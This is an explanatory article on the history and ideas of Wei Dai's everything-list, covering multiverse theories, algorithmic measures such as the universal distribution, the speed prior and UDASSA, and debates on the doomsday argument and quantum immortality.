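# The everything-list: Wei Dai's mailing list on multiverses, anthropic reasoning and decision theory

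## How the list began and the ideas it started from

The everything-list is a public mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and programmer, founded it in 1998. Later that year he proposed b-money, a design for electronic cash that the bitcoin paper cites. The list's members tried to work out what an observer should expect to see if everything exists, and how to make decisions if it does. Some of their ideas reached more people through LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. In 2009 Dai posted a proposal there that became updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses without first updating on what it has observed.

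Dai announced the list on 15 January 1998 to the Extropians, an older mailing list for people who hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology. Dai (1998) suggested five questions for discussion in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*. What is the set of all possible universes? How probable is it, before and after looking at the evidence, that one lives in any particular universe? Why do people believe that the past and future are both non-random, but that the future is more random than the past? Should someone who has observed nothing yet expect a universe with many observers, perhaps infinitely many? How can or should anyone predict the future and "postdict" the past? Apart from the first, the questions are about what to expect, and they take the existence of the other universes as a working assumption.

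He also named three papers to start from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, examined an argument that uses a person's place in the order of human births to infer that humanity will probably end sooner than one would otherwise think. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, built a version of "everything" from programs, and the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, built one from mathematics.

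### The argument on the Extropians list

The new list grew out of a thread that had begun four days earlier, when the programmer Hal Finney brought up fine-tuning. The constants of physics seem to lie in the narrow range that permits life, and some people take this as evidence of a creator. Dai (1998), in *algorithmic complexity of God*, proposed to formalize the question by asking for the shortest program that outputs the parameters of this universe. One kind of program stores the numbers and prints them, while another simulates the evolution of an intelligent being, who then calculates the best parameters for a universe with our kind of life. If the shortest program just prints stored numbers, the parameters are essentially random and have no simpler explanation, but if it simulates the designer, design is the simplest explanation. Nobody could carry out this comparison, since no algorithm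 finds the shortest program for arbitrary data. But the proposal introduced program length as a standard of simplicity, which members of the everything-list would use for years.

In *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, Finney (1998) replied within half an hour that Dai had conflated two questions. The exact values of the constants may contain a great deal of information, because physicists can keep measuring more digits. Why the values fall in the range that allows life is a smaller question, and "one universe with random parameters" does not answer it, because under that theory life almost certainly never appears. Finney preferred to compare two theories under which life is certain. In the first, universes exist with every variation of our parameters, which he thought was "probably a pretty simple theory". In the second, intelligent life evolves in some primordial universe and then creates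 simulations or baby universes with all kinds of physics, including ours.

The next day, Bostrom (1998) raised an objection to the first theory in the same thread. He argued that if all possible worlds exist in equal numbers, we should not expect to live in one as orderly as ours, because for every world like this one there are countless others in which pink elephants sometimes appear from nowhere, or blue blobs form over houses whose street numbers are prime. Three hours later, in a second reply, Finney (1998) explained that he had meant something narrower, a range of universes with different forces and dimensions but no elephants appearing from nowhere. He admitted that this restriction might be as arbitrary as the single universe he had wanted to avoid. Anyone who accepts every possible world for the sake of simplicity has to explain why this one is so regular, and anyone who leaves out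 the irregular worlds has to justify excluding them.

On the morning of 15 January, Anders Sandberg (1998) posted a reference to Schmidhuber's paper in the same thread, noting that computing all universes may be easier than computing one. That afternoon Dai (1998) replied that the paper's ideas were "both similar and complementary" to Tegmark's, though neither Schmidhuber nor Tegmark had cited the other. Dai doubted that the idea of all possible universes was new, and recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had mentioned it in *The Society of Mind* without knowing what to make of it. The realisation that the idea had consequences seemed more recent to him. Dai was unsure whether the Extropians list was the right place to pursue them, and he announced the everything-list within four hours.

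### Members and archives

Dai and Finney knew each other from the cypherpunks, a mailing list whose members promoted cryptography to protect privacy. Tim May, another prominent cypherpunk, joined in July 2002. He told the list that he found its premise rather fanciful and recommended category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, as a better language for the subject. Schmidhuber argued with Dai on the list in December 2000 over how to weigh universes (Dai 2000, *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*). Jacques Mallah signed his messages in the thread *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001) "Physicist / Many Worlder / Devil's Advocate". Bruno Marchal worked at IRIDIA, an artificial intelligence laboratory at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and his web page there linked to the list. Other regulars included Russell Standish, an Australian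 computational scientist.

The list had little traffic at first. In one public archive, a message of 15 January 1999 in the thread *consciousness based on information or computation?* is numbered 292, so members wrote roughly 290 messages in the first year. The numbering reaches 1,297 by late October 1999 and 2,327 by mid-December 2000, or about a hundred messages a month for most of 1999 and about 75 a month after that.

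Dai ran the list from eskimo.com, an internet provider, where it also had its home page (Dai 2002, a cross-posted message in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*). Members were still writing to an eskimo.com address on 13 July 2005, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to Dai's message in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). By 14 January 2007 they were posting to a Google group called "Everything List" (*Evidence for the simulation argument*, 2007), so the list moved between those dates. The Google archive also holds messages from the eskimo.com years. By May 2009 Dai no longer followed the list closely, though he still owned it (Dai 2009, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*). His last thread in the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates from March 2010, when he introduced members to LessWrong.

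The list was still running in January 2026, though on other subjects. On 14 January the *Everything List* page on Google Groups showed 5,812 conversations, 30 of them active since 18 December. One member, John Clark, had started 27 of the 30, mostly with links to news about AI and American politics, and 22 consisted of a single message. The longest, at 16 messages, was about quantum non-locality.

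### Two versions of everything

Tegmark's theory has one postulate, that whatever exists mathematically also exists physically. He follows the mathematician David Hilbert in holding that a structure exists mathematically if its axioms do not contradict one another. Some structures are complex enough to contain observers, which Tegmark calls "self-aware substructures", and these observers perceive the structure they belong to as a physically real world.

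Tegmark went this far because stopping earlier looks arbitrary. If only some mathematical structures are real, physicists must explain why in those structures a proton has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron, or why space has three dimensions. If all are real, the theory has no free parameters to set. Tegmark also held that observation could refute the theory. It implies that what we observe should be the most generic set of observations compatible with our existence, so a single clear case of fine-tuning that observers did not need would refute it. Mathematics allows any number of dimensions, but he argued that space with more than three would have no stable atoms, and therefore no observers. However, "generic" has no meaning without a measure of how much each structure counts, and Tegmark acknowledged that he needed one.

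Schmidhuber's "everything" is smaller and more definite. He counts a universe as possible if a computer could generate it, which requires that time pass in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describe each state. A "Great Programmer" runs all such universes on one machine by switching between their programs. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on for infinitely many programs. The machine eventually computes every moment of every computable universe, and the inhabitants never notice the gaps between steps. Members of the mailing list called such a program a universal dovetailer.

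Running everything in this way takes less information than running one universe. A few lines of code can print every thousand-digit number, but a program that prints one particular number with no pattern in it has to contain the digits. Likewise, a program for one universe with a particular history of random noise has to include a record of that noise, but the program that runs them all does not. As a by-product, Schmidhuber got the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in its own branch. In his version, the branches are the outputs of different programs, which are identical up to some moment and then diverge, so nothing splits.

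### Why universes need weights

Schmidhuber's paper contains an arithmetical version of Bostrom's point about elephants. He used an alphabet of three symbols, but the argument is easier to follow in bits. Suppose the next stretch of a universe's history takes n bits to write down. It could then go 2^n ways. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, and each produces at most one continuation, even if it can use the entire past as input. So fewer than one continuation in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits, and the share halves with every further bit. A future that obeys the laws of physics can be compressed enormously, because the past and the laws fix so much of it. Nearly all continuations therefore have nothing to do with what came before. If all of them exist and count equally, the fact that dropped bread has always hit the floor gives no reason to think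 it will do so next time.

Some universes must therefore count for more than others. List members call a universe's weight its "measure", which plays the role that probability plays when only one possibility is real. Finney (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, insisted that measure is supposed to determine what a universe's inhabitants can expect to experience, and so is more than an abstract number attached to that universe.

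Schmidhuber's paper contains a candidate, the universal distribution. Take a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits, one coin toss for each. The universal distribution assigns to every string of symbols the probability that the machine will output it:

P(s) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that output s,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. The chance of tossing a particular 10-bit program is 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024. For a 20-bit program it is 2^−20, about one in a million. The first program contributes 1,024 times as much as the second, and a string that only 20-bit programs produce would need 1,024 of them to draw level. No complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. Programs for whole universes would be much longer, but the ratio depends only on the difference in length.

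The weights also depend on which machine one picks. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so the choice changes a string's probability by no more than a constant factor, however long the string. This is why the distribution is called "universal". The factor can still be large, because a translation program may be hundreds of bits long, which would outweigh the ten-bit difference in the example. No one can calculate the weights exactly, but Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, was content that they can be approximated, and warned readers that "UD" on the list could mean either the universal distribution or the universal dovetailer.

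Finney was already recommending the idea to the Extropians in August 1998. In *Re: Doomsday Example*, Finney (1998) suggested that a universe with a hundred extra rocks in it has a longer description and so starts out less probable. By the following year the members' standard example was a flying rabbit. Laws of physics with an exception for a magical rabbit take a longer program than the same laws without it. In *Re: Turing vs math*, Finney (1999) summarised the argument as saying that universes with flying rabbits have less measure, so we should not expect to live in one. This answers Bostrom's objection by denying that all worlds are equally numerous. But Finney saw a problem with the argument. The universal dovetailer is itself one of the shortest programs, and its output includes every flying rabbit. To solve this, Dai proposed also counting the information needed to locate an observer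 within a universe, which became part of the theory later known as UDASSA.

### Observers and observer-moments

A measure over universes does not settle which of their inhabitants one should expect to be. The usual starting point was the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom (2001) uses as the first step of the Doomsday argument in *A primer on the Doomsday argument*. Under SSA, each observer should reason as if he or she had been picked at random from all observers. If 90% of observers live under one sun and the rest under two, someone who has not yet looked up should be 90% confident of seeing one sun.

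The assumption becomes contentious when the number of observers is uncertain. In his message about the pink elephants, Bostrom had also asked whether a person's own existence is evidence for a universe with many observers over one with few. Under the self-indication axiom, it is. Bostrom argued against the axiom but conceded that the conclusion of the doomsday argument is hard to escape without it.

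Another question is whether to count observers or observer-moments, where an observer-moment is one moment of one observer's conscious experience. Under the SSA, a person who lives for eighty years and a person who lives for twenty count as one observer each. If the sample is drawn from equally weighted observer-moments, the longer life counts four times as much. Counting moments has an advantage when people have copies or live in branching worlds, because nobody has to decide whether two copies, or one person before and after a branching, are a single observer. The disadvantage is that a moment on its own does not determine which moment its owner should expect next.

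## Weighing universes and moments of experience, 1999 to 2005

In a 14 January post, *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) asked the list what gives a conscious experience more measure. If two computers independently run the same conscious AI program on the same inputs, the experience should have twice the measure it would have on one computer. But suppose the second computer only copies the first one's state after every operation. If consciousness depends on computation, the copying adds no measure, because only one computation is going on. If it depends on information, the copying adds as much as a second run would, because two copies of the AI's state exist at any time.

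Finney first answered that neither arrangement adds anything. He thought it mattered only whether the program runs at all, not how often, how fast or on what hardware. Dai objected that if everything exists, this would give every experience the same measure, and there could then be only finitely many experiences, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one. Finney replied the next day that measure need not come from counting copies, since two branches of a quantum universe can have different probabilities even though there is only one of each.

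The underlying problem was that nobody could say objectively when a physical system runs a given program. A program is a set of abstract states with rules for moving between them, and anyone free to choose which physical events stand for which states can find almost any program in almost any object. Dai leaned towards information partly for this reason. Mallah (1999) replied in *The implementation problem* that this did not avoid the problem, because it is just as hard to define when a physical system contains the right information.

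*Computability of consciousness* (Finney, 1999), posted to the Extropians list in March, reduced the difficulty to three statements that each seem true but cannot all be true: (1) whether a system runs a given program is a matter of interpretation; (2) running the right program creates a conscious being; and (3) whether a conscious being exists is an objective fact. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had given up the second. Anyone who gives up the third has to allow that, from some points of view, a sofa contains Albert Einstein's consciousness as much as his brain ever did. Finney wanted to give up the first. Reading Einstein's thoughts off a sofa takes a much more elaborate mapping than reading them off his brain, and the length of the shortest program for each mapping measures the difference.

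### Creating a universe and finding an observer in it

Dai had already applied a similar idea to the whole multiverse. Finney explained the proposal in a message of 30 January 1999 and again, at greater length, in 2005. In his account, one program generates a universe. A second program takes that universe as input and prints a description of one observer-moment in some standard format. If the first program is n bits long and the second m bits, the universe contributes

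2^(−(n+m))

to the measure of that observer-moment. This is the chance of getting both programs, one after the other, from the coin tosses behind the universal distribution. Joined together, the two are simply one program that prints an observer-moment. The total measure of the moment is the sum over all programs that print it, including those that generate simulations or brains in vats.

Dai was therefore applying the universal distribution directly to experiences, whereas Schmidhuber had applied it to the histories of universes. The absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA) turns the weights into expectations by treating a person's present observer-moment as drawn from all observer-moments in proportion to their measure. Finney called the combination UDASSA in *Summary of UDASSA*. He described the universal distribution as its account of what exists and the ASSA as, roughly, its account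 of what we can know.

Finney tested the formula on a program that counts upward from 1 forever. Its n is tiny, and it eventually prints the number that encodes any given experience. If its whole measure went to that experience, everyone should conclude that they live inside a counting program. But the second program has to specify which number to stop at, which takes about k bits for a description k bits long. The counting program thus contributes no more than a program that stores the description outright. Finney guessed that an observer-moment takes at least gigabytes to describe, so k would be in the billions.

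A crystal fails for the same reason. Its atoms vibrate in so many ways that some selection of the vibrations will match the firing of neurons in any brain, but the program that makes the selection must already contain the whole experience.

An experience in a brain in our universe takes far fewer bits to describe. Finney estimated that the second program could be under 1,000 bits, of which about 300 would pick out the brain's location. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the location. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4×10^80 cubic metres and a brain takes up about a thousandth of one, so there are about 4×10^83 brain-sized places, and specifying one takes about 280 bits. The remaining bits specify the time and how to recognise a firing neuron in the raw physical data. If the laws of physics also fit into a short program, the total is tiny compared with the billions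 of bits needed to store the experience directly. Simulating a brain without a world around it would not shorten the description much. As the list message *Information content of the brain* noted, the simulator itself could be small, but the program would need a table of everything the brain will see, hear, touch, smell and taste over seventy years.

The formula also answers Dai's original question. When a pattern exists twice, either of two locating programs will find it, so its measure doubles, whether the second pattern came from a computation or from copying. In April 1999 Bostrom proposed a harder case, in which the successive states of a simulated mind are stored in separate memory chips laid in a row. He presumed that the row would not be conscious, because its states do not cause one another. Dai believed that even one isolated chip could be enough for an experience.

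These consequences made the proposal unorthodox. Dai thought its advantage was that it gave a computational theory of consciousness without having to define what it means to run a computation. Finney warned that it brings in multiple universes, which a theory of consciousness perhaps should not need, and drops the standard assumption that a mind does not depend on what its computer is made of. He also found it odd to give a mind less weight for being buried in noise, since a pattern of bits does not "know" what surrounds it.

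The oddest result is that bigger and slower brains have more measure. A bigger object is easier to locate. If the locating program has to specify a region of about the brain's own size, a brain with eight times the volume takes three fewer bits to locate and so has eight times the measure. By the same reasoning, a mind that runs 1,000 times more slowly has about 1,000 times the measure. Finney tentatively accepted this, and concluded that people who upload themselves to tiny, very fast computers might lose so much measure that it would be like taking a large risk of death. He had raised a related worry in January 1999, when he asked whether small-brain days should puzzle him if he spent half his days with a big brain and half with a small one. Dai replied that you cannot directly experience your own measure, so nothing would feel different.

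Location alone can have the same effect. *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, notes that if one person is closer to some natural landmark than another, and so takes k fewer bits to find, the closer person has 2^k times the measure, although both seem equally real.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

The universal distribution does not account for running time, so a universe that is slow to compute counts as much as a fast one with a program of the same length. In *on formally describable universes and measures*, Schmidhuber (2000) announced to the list a paper that proposed to change this. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he reasoned that whoever computes the universes probably has limited resources and would choose the most efficient method.

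His method, FAST, works in phases. In phase i it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) instructions. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 instructions and a 10-bit program gets one. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and starts all the programs afresh. Even so, FAST produces every universe as quickly as the fastest program for that universe would by itself, apart from a constant factor. The speed prior then halves the weight of each successive phase:

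S(x) = sum over i = 1, 2, 3, … of 2^(−i) × S_i(x),

where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output in phase i begins with x. A program that needs t steps first gets there in about phase |p| + log₂ t, so it contributes roughly 2^(−2|p|)/t. Doubling the running time halves the weight. But the length of the program now counts twice, once in the coin tosses and once because FAST gives longer programs less time.

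Dai noticed the second effect within two weeks. Under the universal distribution, a particular string of n random bits has a probability of about 2^−n. There are about 2^n such strings, so random histories are common even though each one is improbable. Under the speed prior, each string has a probability of about 2^−2n, so all of them together have a probability of only about 2^−n. The speed prior therefore implies that nothing is truly random. Schmidhuber embraced this conclusion and predicted that some short, fast algorithm determines when each neutron decays, possibly linking neutrons that are far apart. He also put the chance that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it already has at no more than 2^−n, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute.

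Schmidhuber replied to Dai that every prior in the paper gives vanishing probability to truly random universes, and that the speed prior only adds that the hidden algorithm must be fast. Some of those priors are broader than the universal distribution. They allow programs that revise their earlier output, as long as each bit eventually settles, and hidden patterns that nobody could ever detect. Dai answered that Schmidhuber was looking at random universes one at a time. He compared two programs that both contain our laws of physics. One reads its random events directly from the coin tosses, while the other uses the tosses as a program for generating pseudorandom events. The first is probably a little shorter, and it contributes more under all the other priors. Only the speed prior gives more weight to the second. Dai thought this was absurd, because it would make it possible in theory to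 compute the entire history of the universe from a single tea leaf.

This argument is hard to answer, because Schmidhuber's case for penalising slow programs gives no separate reason to penalise information twice. Another objection, apparently also from Dai, was that the speed prior depends on the kind of computer. A quantum computer produces some strings much faster than an ordinary one, and a machine that could keep duplicating itself would outperform FAST altogether. Schmidhuber rejected such machines because nothing we observe requires them.

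If the underlying computer is an ordinary one, the speed prior predicts that large quantum computers should not work. The known methods for simulating one exactly take time that grows exponentially with its size, so universes that contain them get very little weight. In 2002 Dai pointed out that someone who accepted the speed prior and then saw a quantum computer working would have to conclude that they were hallucinating. The evidence so far points against the prediction. In October 2025 Google reported that its Willow chip had measured a quantum interference effect about 13,000 times faster than it estimated a leading supercomputer could. The chip was still small, and a better classical method could narrow the gap, but a believer in the speed prior should have expected such advantages to be very hard to get.

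### What Finney thought the theory predicted

Finney stayed with the universal distribution and, in July 2005, listed eight predictions in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005). Our physical laws and initial conditions should fit into a fairly simple program, and no much simpler program should produce observers nearly as easily. The universe should not be much bigger than it has to be for humans to exist, because extra space makes observers harder to locate. There should not be vastly more aliens or conscious animals than humans, nor vastly more people in the whole future than are alive today. Anyone who finds they are a miniaturised or speeded-up mind should be surprised, unless such minds are numerous enough to make up for their low measure. Almost nobody should have an experience with far less measure than typical ones, such as that of a million-year-old caveman.

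Finney called these "very powerful predictions for such a simple model". But the predictions about aliens, animals and future people come mainly from assuming that we are typical, and would follow from many other ways of weighting observers. Dai had also questioned in 1999 whether that assumption can predict anything. He thought that what you know about who you are supersedes the premise that you were randomly selected, so the premise can explain your situation but can't lead to new conclusions about it.

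### Objections to the universal distribution

Finney raised most of the objections himself. He had been content to approximate the uncomputable weights, but while writing his message of July 2005 he realised that the problem might be worse than he had thought. If measure determines what people experience, then people experience the effects of an uncomputable formula, but he had argued the day before that nobody can interact with actual infinities.

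The choice of universal machine troubled him more, because one machine might make heads more likely and another tails, and "they can't both be right". Someone could also hard-wire a flying-rabbit universe into a machine, so that this universe has a very short program on it. A reply in *Re: Turing vs math* pointed out that such a machine would need millions of states, while the smallest universal machines need only ten or so. This makes the rabbit machine look contrived, but choosing the smallest machine is itself a preference for simplicity, and there is more than one way to measure a machine's size. Finney hoped that one machine would someday prove to be the obvious standard. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, wrote that we do not even know what a justification for choosing one would look like. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) still called the choice a big open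 question with no answer in sight. The problem is milder for ordinary prediction, because changing the machine adds only a bounded number of errors, which matter less as data accumulates, whereas a person asking how much measure their present experience has cannot wait for more data.

Dai's second objection in 2007 was that computation is only a small part of mathematics. Two years earlier he had asked the list about a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this for all programs, so the universal distribution gives such devices a probability of zero, which is too low unless we are certain that they cannot exist. The AI researcher Moshe Looks, whose reply Ben Goertzel passed on, suggested that an AI could still give some probability to a device that solves the problem for all programs up to some enormous size. The AI could then use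 the device in practice, though it could never believe that the device was a true halting oracle, even if it was one. In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that a computer could carry out any reasoning we do about uncomputable things, so the universal distribution already includes that reasoning. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, replied that other, uncomputable distributions include everything this one does, so the argument does not favor it over them.

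Dai had himself defined a measure that covers much more of mathematics, in which a set counts for more the shorter its description in a formal set theory. But this requires choosing a set theory, and it still leaves things out, such as a device that can decide the truth of any statement about sets. He feared that people would program UDASSA into an AI, which would then never accept that anything uncomputable exists, whatever it observed. Marchal objected that even a system as simple as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can understand that uncomputable things exist. By then Dai had also rejected the ASSA and no longer thought that an objective measure was necessary.

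The many-worlds interpretation raises a problem that Dai was the first to point out. Finney assumed a single history when he estimated under 1,000 bits. If the universe splits at every quantum event, the locating program must also find the right branch. Finney guessed that a given observer-moment might occupy only one part in 2^(2^100) of the whole. Finding it would take about 2^100 bits, or 10^30, far more than storing the experience directly, so a many-worlds universe would contribute practically nothing to anyone's measure.

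Finney didn't much like any of his possible solutions, apart from a vague hope that the branches have some structure that makes observers easier to find. Most branches might contain the same people, "Bruno and Russell and all the others", which he called absurd but not impossible. Or the many-worlds interpretation might be false, and a short pseudorandom program might decide what happens. Everything, down to which sperm reached the egg, would then have been fixed since before the big bang, and a theory in which all universes exist would count against many-worlds, the best-known theory of parallel universes.

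### Rediscovery and later work

In April 2011 the AI researcher Paul Christiano independently arrived at the same measure. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano (2011) proposed that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the computation behind it. Dai commented that this had been his own main approach until he gave it up for updateless decision theory, and linked to Finney's summary. Christiano then added a note that the idea was exactly the same as UDASSA.

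Christiano liked the theory because it settled puzzles about copies. If someone splits a computer two atoms thick into two computers, each running the same simulated mind, the number of copies doubles, but each is harder to specify. He expected the two effects to cancel. He also hoped the theory would reproduce the probabilities of quantum mechanics under many worlds, where the probability of an outcome is the square of a number called its amplitude. It would do so if the number of ways to specify an observer-moment grew in proportion to that square. If not, he would tentatively reject the theory. He had no more idea than Finney which machine to choose.

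One commenter objected that a description of a universe plus a pointer to a person can never be shorter than the shortest description of that person's thoughts alone, so the theory favours solipsism. Christiano answered that the universe and pointer probably are that shortest description. The commenter replied that a mental state can be compressed in other ways, and wondered whether Socrates' thoughts contain all of general relativity and quantum mechanics.

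The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pressed this point in 2021. UDASSA's supporters assume that the shortest program for an experience simulates a world and then extracts the experience from it, and that separate parts of the program do these two jobs. He found the first assumption more plausible than the second, because a program might save space by using the same bits for both jobs. He granted that the theory handles infinite universes better than its rivals do. But he disliked the idea that some people with identical evidence are more likely to be "you" because they are easier to locate, and he thought that nobody really knows which experiences the shortest programs give more weight. If he is right, Finney's results about large and slow minds are guesses, because they depend on programs that nobody has written.

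The physicist Markus Müller has developed a similar starting point into a mathematical theory. In *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), he asks why we see anything like an external world at all. His theory begins with an observer's state and uses algorithmic probability to determine which state comes next, whereas UDASSA gives each moment a weight of its own. In *From observers to physics via algorithmic information theory*, Müller explains that the observer will, with high probability, come to have experiences that a simple computational process describes well, and she can call this process her external world.

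It is less obvious that two observers should share a world. Suppose Abby sees Bambi watching a sunrise. Bambi's experiences follow from her own state, so in principle she might be seeing something else entirely, and the body in Abby's world would behave like an observer without having the matching experience. Müller proves that if Bambi is "old" enough, meaning she has a long enough history of observations, the probabilities she experiences will agree with those Abby predicts for her. Finney's theory had no comparable theorem. In a later essay, *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller uses the approach to ask what someone who has signed a contract to have their brain scanned after death should expect to experience next. He assumes that a finite amount of classical information can describe a person, and acknowledges that this is disputed. Dai's formula needs the same assumption, because otherwise no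 program could print an observer-moment.

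## Doomsday, quantum immortality and the theories of Marchal and Standish

The doomsday argument applies the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all humans, to your birth rank. Suppose you think 200 billion and 200 trillion are equally likely as the total number of humans who will ever live, and then learn that you are roughly the 100 billionth. The chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total. Had you initially given the smaller total a probability of only 1%, you would now give it about 91%. If the reasoning is sound, people have systematically underestimated the risk of early extinction, as Bostrom (2001) put it in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. The self-indication assumption, also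 called the self-indication axiom, would cancel the shift exactly, because it multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000 before birth rank is considered.

In September 2007 a member raised the argument in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, a thread Dai (2007) had started with a puzzle about copies. Standish answered that the "disaster" need only be a fall in population. He had calculated that if exponential growth continued, a crash would have to come within a century, and he guessed that a decline to one billion people over a couple of centuries would also fit the argument. He added that the argument would have predicted a disaster only once before, in the golden age of ancient Greece, and that population did fall around 200 BCE. This is weak support for the argument because it is a single success found in hindsight.

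Brent Meeker objected that the reasoning does not depend on the date, so people in any century could have concluded that the end was near. A defender can accept this, because if every human who ever lives bets that they are not among the first 5%, 95% of them win, even though the earliest all lose. Jesse Mazer suggested instead that the head count might be wrong. If later civilisations run many simulations of their past, we could be living late in history without knowing it.

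In January 1999 Dai doubted that being a random sample could yield new predictions, though it could explain who you are. If Dai was right, the doomsday argument fails at its first step. Dai compared being a particular person to holding a hand of cards. Once you have seen your cards, knowing the distribution they came from helps explain why you got them but no longer helps you play. Finney replied that explanations and conclusions are not so different, since a theory that predicted something new and turned out right would supply both. The analogy also assumes a known deck, while the doomsday argument tries to infer how large the deck is. Someone who draws a card numbered 7, without knowing whether the deck has ten cards or a thousand, has learned something about the deck's size.

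In April 1999, Dai and Bostrom discussed a different problem on the Extropians list, which is that equal probabilities for infinitely many observers cannot add up to one. Dai concluded that nobody can be equally likely to be anyone in an infinite universe, not that such universes are impossible. He proposed that a theory of an infinite universe include a "preferred point" that helps determine where you should expect to be. The point would be somewhat arbitrary, like a physical constant, and he suggested the Big Bang as a natural choice. Bostrom thought any choice would be equally arbitrary, and doubted that the Big Bang picks out a single point. If Dai was right, the doomsday argument cannot rely only on counting people, because you are more likely to be some people than others.

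### Quantum immortality

Quantum immortality is the argument that a person should always expect to find themselves alive. According to the many-worlds interpretation, an event that could kill someone does so in some branches and not in others, and nobody experiences being dead. Quantum suicide is the thought experiment in which the dangerous event is deliberate.

The obvious objection is that the surviving branches do not gain measure to make up for the lost ones. After ten events that a person survives in half the branches each time, 1/1,024 of their original measure remains. In all the other branches they are dead and other people have lost them. Bostrom told the list in 2000 that a believer in many worlds should simply want good outcomes to have a high amplitude, and that with this translation "we may continue as if nothing had happened."

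List members traced their disagreement to two sampling rules. Write m(B) for the measure of an observer-moment B. The relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA) gives the probability that B comes next after the present moment A:

m(B) / (sum of m over all moments that continue A).

Branches in which the person has died contain no continuation of A, so they drop out of the sum. The probability of survival is therefore 1 at each event and 1 over all ten. The absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA, also called the absolute self-selection assumption) instead divides by the measure of all moments, which gives the probability that one's present moment is B. Moments after the tenth event then have 1/1,024 of the weight of similar moments before the first, and one should hardly expect to be in them. Standish pointed out in 2005 that the two rules conflict even if both kinds of measure exist. Under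 the RSSA, only the moment of birth comes from an absolute measure. Mallah had called the ASSA a tautology and the RSSA an error, writing in 1999 that it would need "new, strange and complicated laws of psycho-physics".

On 28 January 1999 Dai had set out three options. (I) Consciousness does not flow, and you should expect to experience exactly what you are experiencing now. (IIa) Consciousness flows, but some or most threads end or fade into unconsciousness, and you should expect to experience nothing. (IIb) Consciousness flows and no thread ends, perhaps because threads merge, and you should expect immortality. He thought most people would find (IIb) most appealing, but he preferred (I), at least intellectually, because it was simplest. Option (I) gives you no future experience to expect, so it does not imply immortality.

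*Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) was the fullest attack on quantum immortality. Mallah wrote it partly because he feared that people would act on the idea. He thought the idea's supporters confused measure with probability. Probabilities are ratios of measures, so the two behave alike while nobody dies and the total measure stays constant. When people die, the total shrinks, and the survivors' share of it rises to 100% without any survivor gaining anything. Nothing that happens in one branch can add consciousness to another. He also imagined a case in which the dying copies lived on for a few minutes. Everyone would then agree that something terrible had happened, yet the survivors would be physically the same as if the deaths had been instant. He concluded that, for practical purposes, losing half of one's measure is the same as a 50% chance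 of death.

Mallah's other argument resembles the doomsday argument. If people lived forever at undiminished measure, almost all their moments would come after a normal lifespan, and the chance of finding oneself at an ordinary age would be zero. Standish replied in the thread *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah* that by this reasoning we should all be newborn babies. Mallah (2009) answered that a person who branches into N versions keeps the same total measure, so only deaths reduce it. His argument still allows survival to continue without end at ever-smaller measure. If half the measure is lost in every period, all the later periods together have only as much measure as the first. Mallah accepted that such survival may occur but would not call it immortality.

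Mazer, who found quantum immortality plausible, had noticed the same conflict in 2007. The doomsday argument also applies to one's own life. A random moment has a 5% chance of falling in the first 5% of a lifespan, so someone aged 30 should be 95% confident of dying before 600. Stathis Papaioannou thought both arguments could be right. If everyone lived for exactly 120 years and one minute, you would rarely find yourself older than 120, even though you were certain to live past that age. Standish answered that the ASSA does not guarantee this. *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* argued that an endless conscious lifetime leads to paradox, and drew the more drastic conclusion that a classical computer running a program cannot be conscious at all.

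Mazer wanted to keep both kinds of measure. He pictured observer-moments as tanks of water that constantly pump into one another. The amount in a tank is the moment's absolute measure, and the share of its outflow that goes to another tank is the probability that the other moment comes next. If no level ever changes, every moment B satisfies

P(B) = sum over all moments A of P(A) × P(A → B).

He hoped that this condition, together with a theory of how similar moments are to one another, would determine all the measures. But not all of the measure can flow towards old age. Some of it has to return to moments that feel like an ordinary short life, and Mazer speculated that future minds might relive the lives of people they had merged with.

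Philosophers are still arguing about these questions. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which cites work from 2025, separates the question of what will happen from the question of which futures I will find myself in. It grants that believers in many worlds can reject immortality, but argues that they must then add something to their physics, either a further fact about personal identity or a rule about what rational people should value. Adding such a rule seems a small concession, since most people already care whether their lives continue. The paper considers only idealised cases in which death and branching coincide. Real deaths are mostly gradual, which is why Tegmark, who publicised the thought experiment, did not expect to live for ever.

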